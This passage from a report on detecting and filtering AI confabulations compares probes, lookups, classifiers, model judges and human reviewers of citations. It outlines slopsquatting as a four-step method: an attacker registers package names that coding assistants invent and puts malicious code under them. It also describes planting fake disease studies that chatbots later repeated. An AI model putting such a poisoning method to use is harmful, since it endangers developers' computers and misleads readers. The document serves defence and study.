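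To get labels, the researchers had open models write long answers about science, court cases, famous people and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers. If it found no support, or too little information to decide, the entity counted as invented, so a real but obscure person could be mislabeled. On a sample of 50 entities, a human annotator agreed with the labels 84% of the time. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeling system caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as invented.

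The training set had about 25,000 answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models. An "adapted probe" is a probe combined with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Test | Semantic entropy: AUROC | Semantic entropy: recall | Linear probe: AUROC | Linear probe: recall | Adapted probe: AUROC | Adapted probe: recall |
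|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 39% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 26% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 55% | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes clearly beat semantic entropy, especially on long answers. The labels contain errors, so some of the probes' apparent false alarms may be actual fabrications, and some of their apparent successes may be real names that the search failed to confirm.

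Running a probe adds almost no computation, because it reads numbers that the model computes anyway. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training data. Adapters can also change what the model writes, but the researchers limited this by penalizing departures from the original model. With this penalty, the AUROC on the smaller Llama model was still 0.89. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so a customer of a closed model could pass its answers through an open model with a probe, though this requires a second model run.

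A 10% false-positive rate per entity is too high for blocking whole answers. If an answer contains 30 genuine names and dates and the errors are independent, the probe has a 96% chance of flagging at least one of them. If the application highlights the flagged words instead, the reader sees about three unnecessary highlights but still gets the answer.

The probes also target invented things more than false relations between real things, such as the claim about Charles Lindbergh and the moon. The labeling system sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues count these errors among their method's main gaps.

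### What the Detectability Gap results mean for blocking

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that caught 66%, 69% and 88% of errors on three sets of factual questions, with a false-positive rate of at most 30%. These figures come from LLaDA 8B, a small diffusion language model. LLaDA starts with masked positions and fills them in over 128 steps, rather than writing from left to right as ordinary chatbots do.

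The detector checks the unfinished text at 31 points. It uses how early and how confidently the model settles on words, whether parallel attempts at the same question agree, and features of the question itself. An answer is flagged if its score crosses the threshold at any of these points, and the 30% limit applies to the total after all 31. Half the detections on the first set came by step 28, so a warning could appear long before the answer is complete.

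The researchers divided the errors into those where at least two of three attempts gave the same wrong answer and those where the wrong answers varied.

| Question set | All errors caught | Repeated errors caught | Varying errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66% | 58% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 63% | 85% |
| PopQA | 88% | 84% | 94% |

LLaDA got between 50% and 72% of these questions wrong, so there were few correct answers to flag by mistake. If a chatbot instead gave 10,000 answers and 5% were wrong, a filter with the same rates would block between 330 and 440 of the 500 wrong answers and up to 2,850 (30%) of the 9,500 correct ones. At that upper limit, its precision would be only 10% to 13%.

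The true false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower. Darshan and colleagues labeled a question as an error only if all three attempts missed the right answer, so a question with two wrong attempts and one right one counted as correct. Some of the "false" alarms were therefore probably about wrong answers. Correcting for this is unlikely to lower a rate near 30% enough for blocking, and the researchers propose the detector only as a source of early warnings. Several of its features also exist only in diffusion models, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate a similar detector would be on an ordinary chatbot.

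### When the model repeats the same false answer

LLaDA answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. The semantic entropy of those answers is zero, as it would be for three correct ones.

Such errors made up 59% to 77% of the errors by LLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% to 30% of those by Dream 7B, another diffusion model. These shares depend on what counts as the same answer. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to imply the other, LLaDA's share fell to between 20% and 44%.

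A detector based only on disagreement between attempts had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.34 to 0.55 on errors that repeated. This contrast is partly circular, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them, so they also tried other measures, such as differences in wording across the full responses. The gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. A detector that used only how LLaDA or Dream filled in a single answer scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so these errors can still be detected, though less reliably.

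A detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If r is the share of repeated errors, then:

overall AUROC = r × AUROC on repeated errors + (1 − r) × AUROC on varying errors

For LLaDA on TriviaQA, the method's score is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or about 0.61. For Dream on PopQA, it scores 0.74 despite being worse on both kinds of error, because only 16% of errors there were repeated. The same detector could therefore lose much of its value if an operator switches to a model with more consistent errors.

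A model may repeat an error because its training data contains a common misconception, but some errors occur on questions it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then varied the prompt in ways an ordinary user might. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The measures included semantic entropy, and the researchers set the cut-off for "certain" to avoid exaggerating the problem.

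Word probabilities don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. LLaDA's average confidence on TriviaQA was 0.951 when it was right and 0.950 when it was wrong. Pawar and colleagues found that when all the samples agreed, a score based on word probabilities often separated wrong answers from right ones. Even so, 21% to 56% of the unanimous errors looked more certain than the typical correct answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that existing techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

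### Ranking answers for review

The strongest result above is the adapted probe's 95% recall on short trivia answers at a 10% false-positive rate. If 5% of answers are wrong, two of every three blocked answers would be correct. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.55%. Pawar and colleagues tested rates down to 1%, and the share of errors their detectors caught at such strict settings varied greatly between datasets. On the financial summaries and a small set of long questions, raising the allowed rate from 5% to 15% helped little.

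The same scores are much more useful for deciding what to check first. Take 1,000 names in long answers, 50 of them invented. At the adapted probe's rates, an editor who checks the 131 names with the highest scores will find about 36 of the inventions. Checking 131 names at random would find six or seven. The 95 genuine names in the pile cost the editor some time, but no reader loses a correct answer. (The operator still has to choose how many to check, which depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.)

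Replacing a risky answer with "I don't know" is still an automatic block, but a mild one, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Obeso and colleagues tried this on a set of hard factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping the model when the probe's score rose too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers judged the method too unreliable for production.

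A high score can also trigger a search for evidence. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.58 on a set of questions about scientists, and detectors that read activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker given the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. The comparison favours the checker, since a real search may not find such complete and accurate profiles.

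Any of these uses leaves errors that the model repeats confidently at the bottom of the queue. An operator who checks only high-scoring answers would probably never look up Masahito Noto, so some review time has to go to a random sample of answers that look certain.

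## How each filter copes with errors it has not seen before

Someone chose the errors in every test described so far, so the results are good evidence only of how filters handle similar errors. In use, a filter will also encounter errors that differ from these in one of three ways.

A new instance is another example of a familiar error, such as a second invented paper. A new kind is an error that the filter's designers did not anticipate. For example, a travel chatbot might tell a customer "I have cancelled your booking" when it has not. Every name in that answer could be real, and a designer worried about invented hotels would have written no check for it. A new setting is a familiar error from a different model or in a different subject, such as an invented court case from a chatbot whose filter was trained on invented drug trials.

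| Filter | New instance | New kind | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Misses it | Misses it | Catches only items already listed |
| Registry lookup | Catches it if the registry is complete | Misses it unless it names something unreal | Works if a good registry covers the subject |
| Logical constraint | Catches it if it breaks the constraint | Catches it only by luck | Works wherever the constraint holds |
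| Learned classifier | Does about as well as in its tests | Unpredictable | Often less accurate, and may need a new threshold |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Catches it if the answers vary | Catches it if the answers vary | Depends on how consistently the new model errs |

A lookup can catch an invented name the first time a model writes it, because it rejects any name that isn't on a list of real ones. The PyPI registry lists every real package on PyPI, but the number of possible invented names is practically unlimited, so a blocklist can hold only a few of them. If a model invents "quickparse-tools" today and "quickparse-utils" tomorrow, a lookup catches both, while a blocklist updated overnight with the first name misses the second.

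A lookup does worse with new items that are real, such as a paper that appeared this morning and isn't in any index yet.

### How often the same invention returns

A blocklist's recall can't exceed the share of confabulations that repeat something already on the list. For software packages, that share could be large. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time, though 39% never did. These figures are close to a best case for a blocklist, because each rerun used the same prompt and model.

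Errors also recur within a conversation. In a test by Fan and colleagues, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a chatbot's first answer appeared again later. A filter could block these repeats by keeping a temporary list of wrong references for each conversation. But the figure doesn't show what share of the later errors were repeats, which determines the list's recall.

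One invented paper, "Education Governance and Datafication", has appeared so often that researchers have studied it. Models attribute it to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who are real education researchers. Williamson traced its spread in a blog post, and Dirk Spennemann (2026) then studied how models come to produce it. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, he found that such citations combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent.

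However, predictable parts don't guarantee that a model will repeat the same citation exactly. A model that draws on 20 plausible authors, 20 title phrases and ten journals can produce 4,000 different references. A filter could list the parts instead of whole citations, but it would also block the real papers that Williamson and Piattoeva have written together on related subjects.

People also repeat each other's errors. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in papers on AI and computer security and confirmed 739 as invalid. One wrong citation appeared in 16 papers. Their authors may have copied it from one another, and there is no evidence that a model wrote it. In the study's survey, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting bibliography entries without checking them, so a single invented reference could spread without any model producing it twice.

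### When an invented item gets a real record

A blocklist works better when the same invented item recurs, but recurrence can cause a lookup to fail. The more often the item appears, the more likely someone is to create a record for it, and the lookup will then let it through.

With software packages, an attacker can do this deliberately:

1. The attacker asks coding assistants many ordinary programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
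2. The attacker repeats the questions and keeps the names that recur.
3. The attacker registers one of those names on a public registry such as PyPI or npm, where anyone can publish, and uploads malicious code under it.
4. An assistant later suggests the same name to another user, whose computer downloads the attacker's package.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Bar Lanyado, one of the first to study it, noticed that models recommended "huggingface-cli", a name that was not on PyPI, so he registered a harmless, empty package under it. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and he found the name in installation instructions that Alibaba had published. Some of the downloads may have come from automated tools, but the instructions show that the invented name had reached real projects.

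A lookup would have blocked "huggingface-cli" the day before Lanyado registered it and passed it the day after, although the models' advice was the same. A stricter rule could reject every package registered after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned such a name from real use. That would stop newly registered traps, but it would also block genuine new packages that the assistant found by searching. It would also miss traps that an attacker registered before that date under names an older model invented. A company can avoid most of these problems by allowing only packages its own staff have approved, but someone then has to review each new one.

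An invented paper can get a Google Scholar entry without an attacker's involvement once somebody cites it, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues describe a reference that they could trace only to such entries, though they don't show that a model invented it.

This affects audits as well as filters. Topaz's team searched Google Scholar, among other databases, so an invented reference with an entry there would have counted as real. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, so the invented references were still there for others to copy and for search engines to index.

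A checker can also repeat its earlier mistakes. Xu and colleagues' software searches academic databases and then the wider web, and stores the results to save time. If it accepts an invented title because a web page mentions it, it may keep accepting that title without searching again. A designer can reduce this risk by accepting only records from a publisher or library, but the checker will then reject some older and more obscure works.

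Both kinds of filter can pass a false answer when its source describes something that doesn't exist. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called bixonimania and posted two fake studies of it on a preprint server. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real within weeks, and that peer-reviewed papers later cited the studies. While the preprints were online, a lookup would have confirmed that they existed, and a groundedness classifier would have approved an answer that summarised them accurately. The researchers planted these fakes, so the case shows that such contamination is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

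### Learned detectors away from their training data

How well a learned classifier handles unfamiliar errors depends on what it learned from its training examples. If most of the false statements in those examples are long and full of numbers, the classifier may learn to flag long, numerical statements, in which case it will miss short false ones.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, was an early test of whether learned filters work on unfamiliar tasks. Using models that are now obsolete, the team trained probes to detect a model's errors on one task, such as trivia, and tested them on others, such as mathematics or classifying film reviews. The probes usually did better than chance on a new task but rarely better than a simple score based on the model's word probabilities, which needs no training. They transferred best between tasks that require similar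 skills. Orgad's team concluded that a model has several task-specific signals of error rather than a universal one.

Obeso and colleagues got better results in 2025. Their probes, trained only on invented names and dates in long answers, also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems. But probes trained on short trivia answers were less accurate on long ones, so the choice of training examples matters.

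*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader transfer test on a related task. Its detectors judge whether a text breaks a rule or is unsafe, not whether it is false, so the results are only indirect evidence about confabulation. The researchers built the detectors by subtracting a model's average activations on violating texts from its average on compliant ones. A new text's score depends on how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. The method needs only about ten labeled pairs of texts from each dataset.

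The researchers calibrated this detector on ten of the eleven datasets and tested it on the other one, leaving out each dataset once. The average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 when the calibration texts came from the same dataset as the test. On a set of legal questions it was 0.55, close to guessing. The datasets covered safety and regulatory compliance, and when they left out all the datasets of one type, the AUROC on that type was about 0.5. A classifier that only counts words also averaged 0.73 on the left-out datasets, so reading the model's internals gave no overall advantage there.

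Thresholds transfer even less well than rankings, which is a bigger problem for blocking. When Sadhu and colleagues used a single threshold across subjects, the false-positive rate at 95% recall rose to between 77% and 94%. They also tested several guard models, which are classifiers that developers release to screen chatbot inputs and outputs. At their original thresholds, these models caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory violations. One of them, Qwen3Guard, ranked violations above compliant cases quite well (AUROC 0.91), but its F1 was only 16%. Resetting its threshold with ten labeled pairs from the new subject raised F1 to 80%.

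An operator who moves a classifier to a new subject may therefore recover much of the lost performance with a small labeled sample. But the 80% comes from a test with equal numbers of violations and compliant cases, and precision would be much lower if violations were rare.

A change of model can also change the errors that a classifier meets. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the unverified citations of ten models by how closely their titles resembled real ones. About 31% were corrupted versions of real titles and 6% resembled nothing in the databases. The mix varied considerably between models, and OpenAI's newer models tended to produce citations loosely inspired by real work instead of near-copies of particular papers. A classifier trained on near-copies would be less well prepared for those. (The study is less reliable as a measure of fabrication, because 58% of its unverified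 citations were probably real papers that narrowly failed the title match.)

### Detectors that ignore the rule

Good results on new examples can also be misleading if those examples contain the same superficial clues as the old ones. Sadhu and colleagues found this problem in a compliance detector, which had an AUROC of 0.952 on cases that paired a regulation with a description of what someone did. When they deleted the regulation and refitted the detector, the AUROC was 0.955. The detector could evidently pick out descriptions that sounded like violations without the regulation.

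They then built a test in which that would not work. Each item combines two rules with two situations, as in this simplified example about keeping customer records:

| | Company deletes records after 30 days | Company deletes records after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

The test has 200 sets of rules and situations. In each set, every rule and every situation appears once with a violation and once without, so a detector can't identify violations from either one alone and has to compare the two. The labels follow from comparing numbers.

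Every inexpensive detector did little better than guessing. Activation-based detectors not retrained for this test scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the guard models did about the same. Guard models such as Llama Guard 3 never receive the rule, so their results are unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard does receive it but still scored only 0.535. In a separate test, it correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct.

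Training a probe directly on the new test raised the best score to 0.67. A general language model scored 0.51 when it had to answer in one word and 0.85 when it could reason step by step. The 0.85 comes from only 40 of the 200 sets and took more computation, so it is evidence that the test is solvable but doesn't establish how much reasoning helps in general.

A groundedness classifier must compare a claim with a source text, but it may learn to judge how plausible the claim sounds instead. This risk does not mean that confabulation detectors ignore their sources. MiniCheck's training pairs, for example, keep the claim the same while changing the document, which should discourage the shortcut. An operator can test a classifier for it by editing the source. If a hotel's page gives the pool's closing time as 9 p.m., the operator can change the page to 11 p.m. and see whether the score for "the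 pool closes at 9 p.m." drops. If it barely moves, the classifier is probably judging plausibility, and its benchmark results are a poor guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar hotel.

### Why examples of errors matter

These experiments test particular detectors, while *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Amin Karbasi and colleagues, 2025) examines what any detector could learn, even with unlimited time. The answer depends on whether the detector's training includes false statements labeled as false.

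In this setup, the true statements form a fixed set that is not given to the detector. The detector has only a list of candidate sets, one of which is the right one. It receives true statements one at a time and can check which statements the language model is able to produce. After each new statement, it gives a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false one. The detector succeeds if, after finitely many wrong verdicts, all its later verdicts are right.

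The following example shows why this can be impossible. An archive holds letters numbered from 1 upwards. It may stop at some number or continue forever, and the detector has to allow for every possibility. The language model outputs the claim that every number has a letter, which is a confabulation unless the archive continues forever.

1. The detector learns that letter 1 exists, and hears this repeatedly. The archive might hold only that letter, so a successful detector must eventually conclude that the model confabulates.
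2. As soon as it does, it learns that letter 2 exists. The archive might stop there, so after enough repetitions the detector must again conclude that the model confabulates.
3. The same thing happens with letter 3, letter 4 and so on.
4. If this never ends, the archive is endless and the model was right all along. But the detector has accused it of confabulating infinitely many times and never settled on the correct verdict.

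Waiting longer before flagging an output doesn't solve the problem, because the next letter can always arrive after the wait ends. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting confabulation in this sense is equivalent to identifying the true set from examples of its members, which earlier work in learning theory had shown to be impossible for most collections of candidate sets.

Labeled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the archive stops at letter 40 and the detector also receives false statements marked as false. It can classify the model as accurate until one of those statements matches something the model produces. Eventually it receives "letter 41 exists" marked as false and permanently changes its verdict. If the archive is endless, no such statement arrives and the verdict stays the same. Karbasi and colleagues show that labeled errors make detection possible for every collection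 whose candidate sets can be put in a numbered list.

The theorem is a reason to collect examples of errors. However, it assumes that the labels are always right and eventually cover every statement, but annotators disagree and no company can label everything. It also assumes that the facts and the model stay the same. It applies to the model as a whole, while a filter has to assess each answer. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the detector will take.

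The impossibility result also has a narrow scope. By its standard, a detector that is right 99% of the time but never becomes perfect is a failure, though many operators would be glad to have it. A filter that consults a complete registry already has the set of valid items, which the theorem's detector must work out from examples. If the registry is PyPI, the filter can tell that a package name is invented without having seen an invented one.

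### From invented sources to misdescribed ones

The errors are also changing. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (28 November 2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". It probably referred to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

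In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to newer models, and recent ones such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. They classify the 2023 finding as "expired", which means that the fitted trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, in this case 11% or below. The label alone doesn't mean that the problem has disappeared, and some of the models they tested still fabricated references.

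Published papers had not shown the same improvement by early 2026. Retraction Watch reported that in the first seven weeks of the year, one in 277 papers in the *Lancet* audit contained a fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result because biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so authors had written most of these with models from 2025 or earlier. Many people also keep using old models, as Topaz pointed out in response to the Stanford work, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, according to the same article.

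A model that stops inventing sources can still misdescribe real ones. Fan and colleagues measured reference errors separately from content errors, where the source does not support what the model attributes to it. With web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model since superseded, had a reference error rate of 6.4% and a content error rate of 51.6%. If both rates have the same denominator, at least 45% of the checked items had an acceptable reference but unsupported content. Another model's content error rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5% with web search. Misdescription may therefore be declining too, but more slowly than invention, and so making up a larger share of the remaining errors.

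Some search-based systems write citations in a way that would produce this pattern. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design in which the model writes only an identifier for each document it retrieved. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier is valid and replaces it with the full reference from a database. Because the model never writes an author or title, it has almost no opportunity to invent a paper. However, it still writes the sentence before the citation, and nothing in this process checks whether the paper supports that sentence.

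Evidence of a shift in published papers is harder to find because the large audits check for missing works. If every author replaced invented references with misdescribed real ones, Zhao and colleagues' count of missing titles would fall to its old level, and the problem would appear to be solved.

Even a perfect lookup becomes less useful as invented papers make up a smaller share of errors. Suppose that of every 100 citations by an older model, ten name papers that don't exist and ten misdescribe real ones. The lookup catches half of these errors. If a newer model invents one paper and misdescribes five in 100 citations, the same lookup catches one error in six. A lookup that sometimes flags real papers also loses precision, because there are fewer invented papers to catch.

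Errors involving software packages have changed less. Queen and Zou classify the finding that models invent package names as "weakened" rather than expired, so a lookup before installation can still catch invented names. The names a model still invents consistently are also the most useful for an attacker to register.

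## Case-by-case assessment by model judges and by people

If an output cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't contain, the citation passes every registry lookup, and a classifier trained on other errors may miss it too. To catch the error, a person or a language model with a search tool has to open the paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

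A model judge is a language model that assesses a single output on its own evidence. Suppose a chatbot writes about Marie Curie, "She won the physics prize in 1911." The judge might proceed as follows:

1. It rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911."
2. It searches for pages about Curie's Nobel Prizes.
3. It weighs the results. A page that mentions only "her 1911 Nobel Prize" is compatible with the claim but doesn't settle it. The Nobel Foundation's list gives physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911.
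4. It gives a verdict with a reason: the claim is false because the 1911 prize was for chemistry.

The person, the prize and the year are all real, so looking up each one would find nothing wrong. The same instructions also work for a claim about a bridge or a drug, so nobody has to foresee the specific error.

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a judge of this kind in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It split long answers into about 16,000 single facts and ran several Google searches on each. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of the facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the judge in 76 of them. If those 100 were typical, the judge wrongly disagreed with the annotators on about 7% of all facts (28% × 24%), and it also made an unknown number of errors that the annotators shared. The judge cost $0.19 per answer, compared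 with $4 for the annotators. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and the annotators were crowd workers, not experts, so the price gap is more informative today than the accuracy figures.

There is less evidence on newer judges. The 84% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4 and a human annotator in Obeso's study comes from only 50 names, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 71% and 93%. Search can also make a judge worse. In one case, GPT-5.1 labelled a reference fake on the basis of a single failed database search.

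The most detailed recent figures come from GPTZero, which sells a checker called Hallucination Check. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, say it combines judgement with fixed rules. The software first sets aside citations that nobody can check online, such as private letters. It looks for the others in GPTZero's own database, in bibliographic services and on the web. It then compares each citation with the best candidates and labels the title, authors, journal, date, URL and DOI each as matching, partly matching or not matching. Fixed rules turn these labels into a verdict. A citation whose title or authors don't match is "fake", while one with only a wrong year "exists with minor issues".

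The comparison needs judgement because changing one word in a title may or may not change which work it refers to. "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" are the British and American titles of the same book. But changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" gives the title of a different work. A formula that counts changed letters, like the one in CheckIfExist, can't distinguish these cases.

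GPTZero tested the checker on 98 difficult citations from its own past investigations, 52 of them fake. The checker caught 49 of the fakes and wrongly flagged two of the other 46 citations. It also wrongly flagged two of 419 genuine citations from published papers, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 1.7%.

Even a 0.5% false-positive rate is too high for automatic rejection. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv are fabricated. At that rate, the checker would catch about 37 of the 39 fakes in 10,000 references and wrongly flag about 48 genuine ones, so more than half of the references it flagged would be genuine. A paper with 50 genuine references would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false flag.

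Only the final rules in Shmatko and Esau's pipeline are strictly deterministic, although they describe the whole pipeline that way. Search results change, and a language model may label the same pair of titles differently on another day. Their report gives no results for repeated runs. An operator can run a judge several times to measure the variation, and take a majority vote to reduce it. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right about 97% of the time. But if an old conference paper is missing from every index the judge searches, all three runs will probably return the same wrong verdict.

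A judge's written reasons make its verdict easier to check, though those reasons may not have produced the verdict. In the compliance-detector audit by Sadhu and colleagues, one detector usually picked out the right clause but rarely changed its verdict when the researchers reversed that clause. To confirm a verdict, a reviewer should open the source instead of relying on the judge's explanation.

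### How well people check references

Expert reviewers seldom notice invented references on their own. In late 2025, GPTZero scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR and confirmed that 50 contained at least one fake citation. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that three to five experts had reviewed each of the 50, and most had missed the fakes. Some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the accepted papers still contained at least 100 confirmed fakes, including one attributed to "John Doe and Jane Smith".

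Reviewers read a paper mainly for its argument and results, and few look up dozens of references. They do much better when software flags the references to check. In the ICLR sample, GPTZero's software flagged 90 papers, and the company's staff confirmed 50 of them. Automatic rejection would have removed the other 40 too. If all the unflagged papers were sound, the software wrongly flagged 40 of 250 sound papers, or 16%, which is close to the one-in-five chance calculated above.

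ICLR ran its own check on all submissions and reported that its checker had a "significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For instance, it flagged references to genuine papers whose non-English titles the submitting authors had translated. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the selection, then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fake references and opened an appeal channel for any it had flagged by mistake.

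The two checks are hard to reconcile. GPTZero confirmed a fake reference in one paper out of six, but ICLR rejected only 779 of its 19,525 submissions (4%) for all procedural and content violations combined. Possible reasons are that GPTZero's sample was unrepresentative, that authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, and that the chairs used a stricter definition of a fake. GPTZero's confirmed cases include real papers cited with the wrong authors, while ICLR counted references with "egregiously incorrect" details, and careful people could disagree about which errors are egregious.

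People who check a machine's flags also tend to accept them, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

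The effect may be smaller for references than for mammograms, because a reference is easier to check. The reviewer can look for the cited work. But the software flags a reference because a search failed, and a reviewer who repeats the search in the same databases will probably fail too. The second failure is not independent evidence that the work doesn't exist.

Adding reviewers helps only if they judge separately. Suppose each of three reviewers would accept a false flag 20% of the time. If they work independently, all three will accept it in 0.8% of cases. If the second and third follow the first, the rate stays at 20%. A conference could check how readily its reviewers accept false flags by adding references it knows are genuine to the flagged ones and counting how many of these the reviewers declare fake. It could also publish the share of flags that reviewers overturn, to show whether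 they accept every flag. GPTZero's staff overturned the flags on 44% of flagged papers. ICLR's account doesn't include a comparable figure.

A reviewer with enough time to check flagged references can find that all of them are real. Tay took 100 references from reports by Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers, and ran them through an automated verifier. The verifier flagged seven as suspicious, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all seven were real. Some were listed in the databases under the title of another version, and some had no DOI. In one case the export had shortened "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen".

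This kind of checking is slow. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers with 50 references each, and its software wrongly flags 0.5% of the references, or about 5,000. If three people each spend five minutes on every false flag, clearing innocent authors takes 1,250 hours of work, not counting the time needed to review fabricated references.

### What formulas do better than experts

The main argument for judging case by case is that no designer can list every exception in advance. A chair who reads German can recognise a German paper cited under a translated title, and a chair who sees "letter to author" knows not to expect a Crossref record. A person can also give reasons that an author can answer, whereas an author told only that a classifier gave the paper 0.93 has nothing to rebut. For example, if the chairs write that reference 14 appears in no catalogue and its DOI leads to a paper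 on soil chemistry, the author can send a copy of the cited work.

But people are often worse than formulas at combining evidence. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the psychologist William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were experienced, and it was larger when the experts' evidence included an interview with the person.

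A common explanation is that a formula always gives the same evidence the same weight, while an expert's weighting shifts from case to case. The standard objection is that formulas miss exceptions. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows the man has just broken his leg, so the observer should overrule the formula. Meehl and his co-authors later warned, however, that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula treat too many cases as exceptions.

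Grove's result doesn't carry over well to the question of whether a cited paper exists. The studies compared ways of combining information into a prediction, but a chair who doubts a reference can get more information by writing to a library or asking the author for a copy, and a single copy proves that the paper exists. The formulas also came from cases with known outcomes, and a new kind of confabulation may not resemble past ones.

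The result applies better to decisions made after the facts are known. Two chairs may agree that a paper has one invented reference and three that list the wrong authors, and still disagree about whether to reject it. More searching won't help, because they disagree about how to weigh the same evidence. Grove's experts did poorly at that task, although here no later outcome could prove either chair right. A written rule at least treats authors with the same faults alike.

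Grove's finding about interviews applies to appeals only by analogy, but it is a reason to give a copy of the cited work more weight than an author's persuasive account of how the mistake happened.

### Confirming the reference and choosing the penalty

EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, adopted a rule of this kind in 2026. The conference permits AI writing assistance but acts against hallucinated citations, according to its *Call for Main Conference Papers*. GPTZero's software scanned the references in every submission, and chairs then checked the flagged ones.

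EMNLP published the outcome on 28 August. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells its own reference checker, summarises the statement. EMNLP rejected a submission if it met either of two conditions:

- At least one reference had the title of a paper that doesn't exist.
- At least three references had seriously wrong authors, meaning that at least half of the names didn't match.

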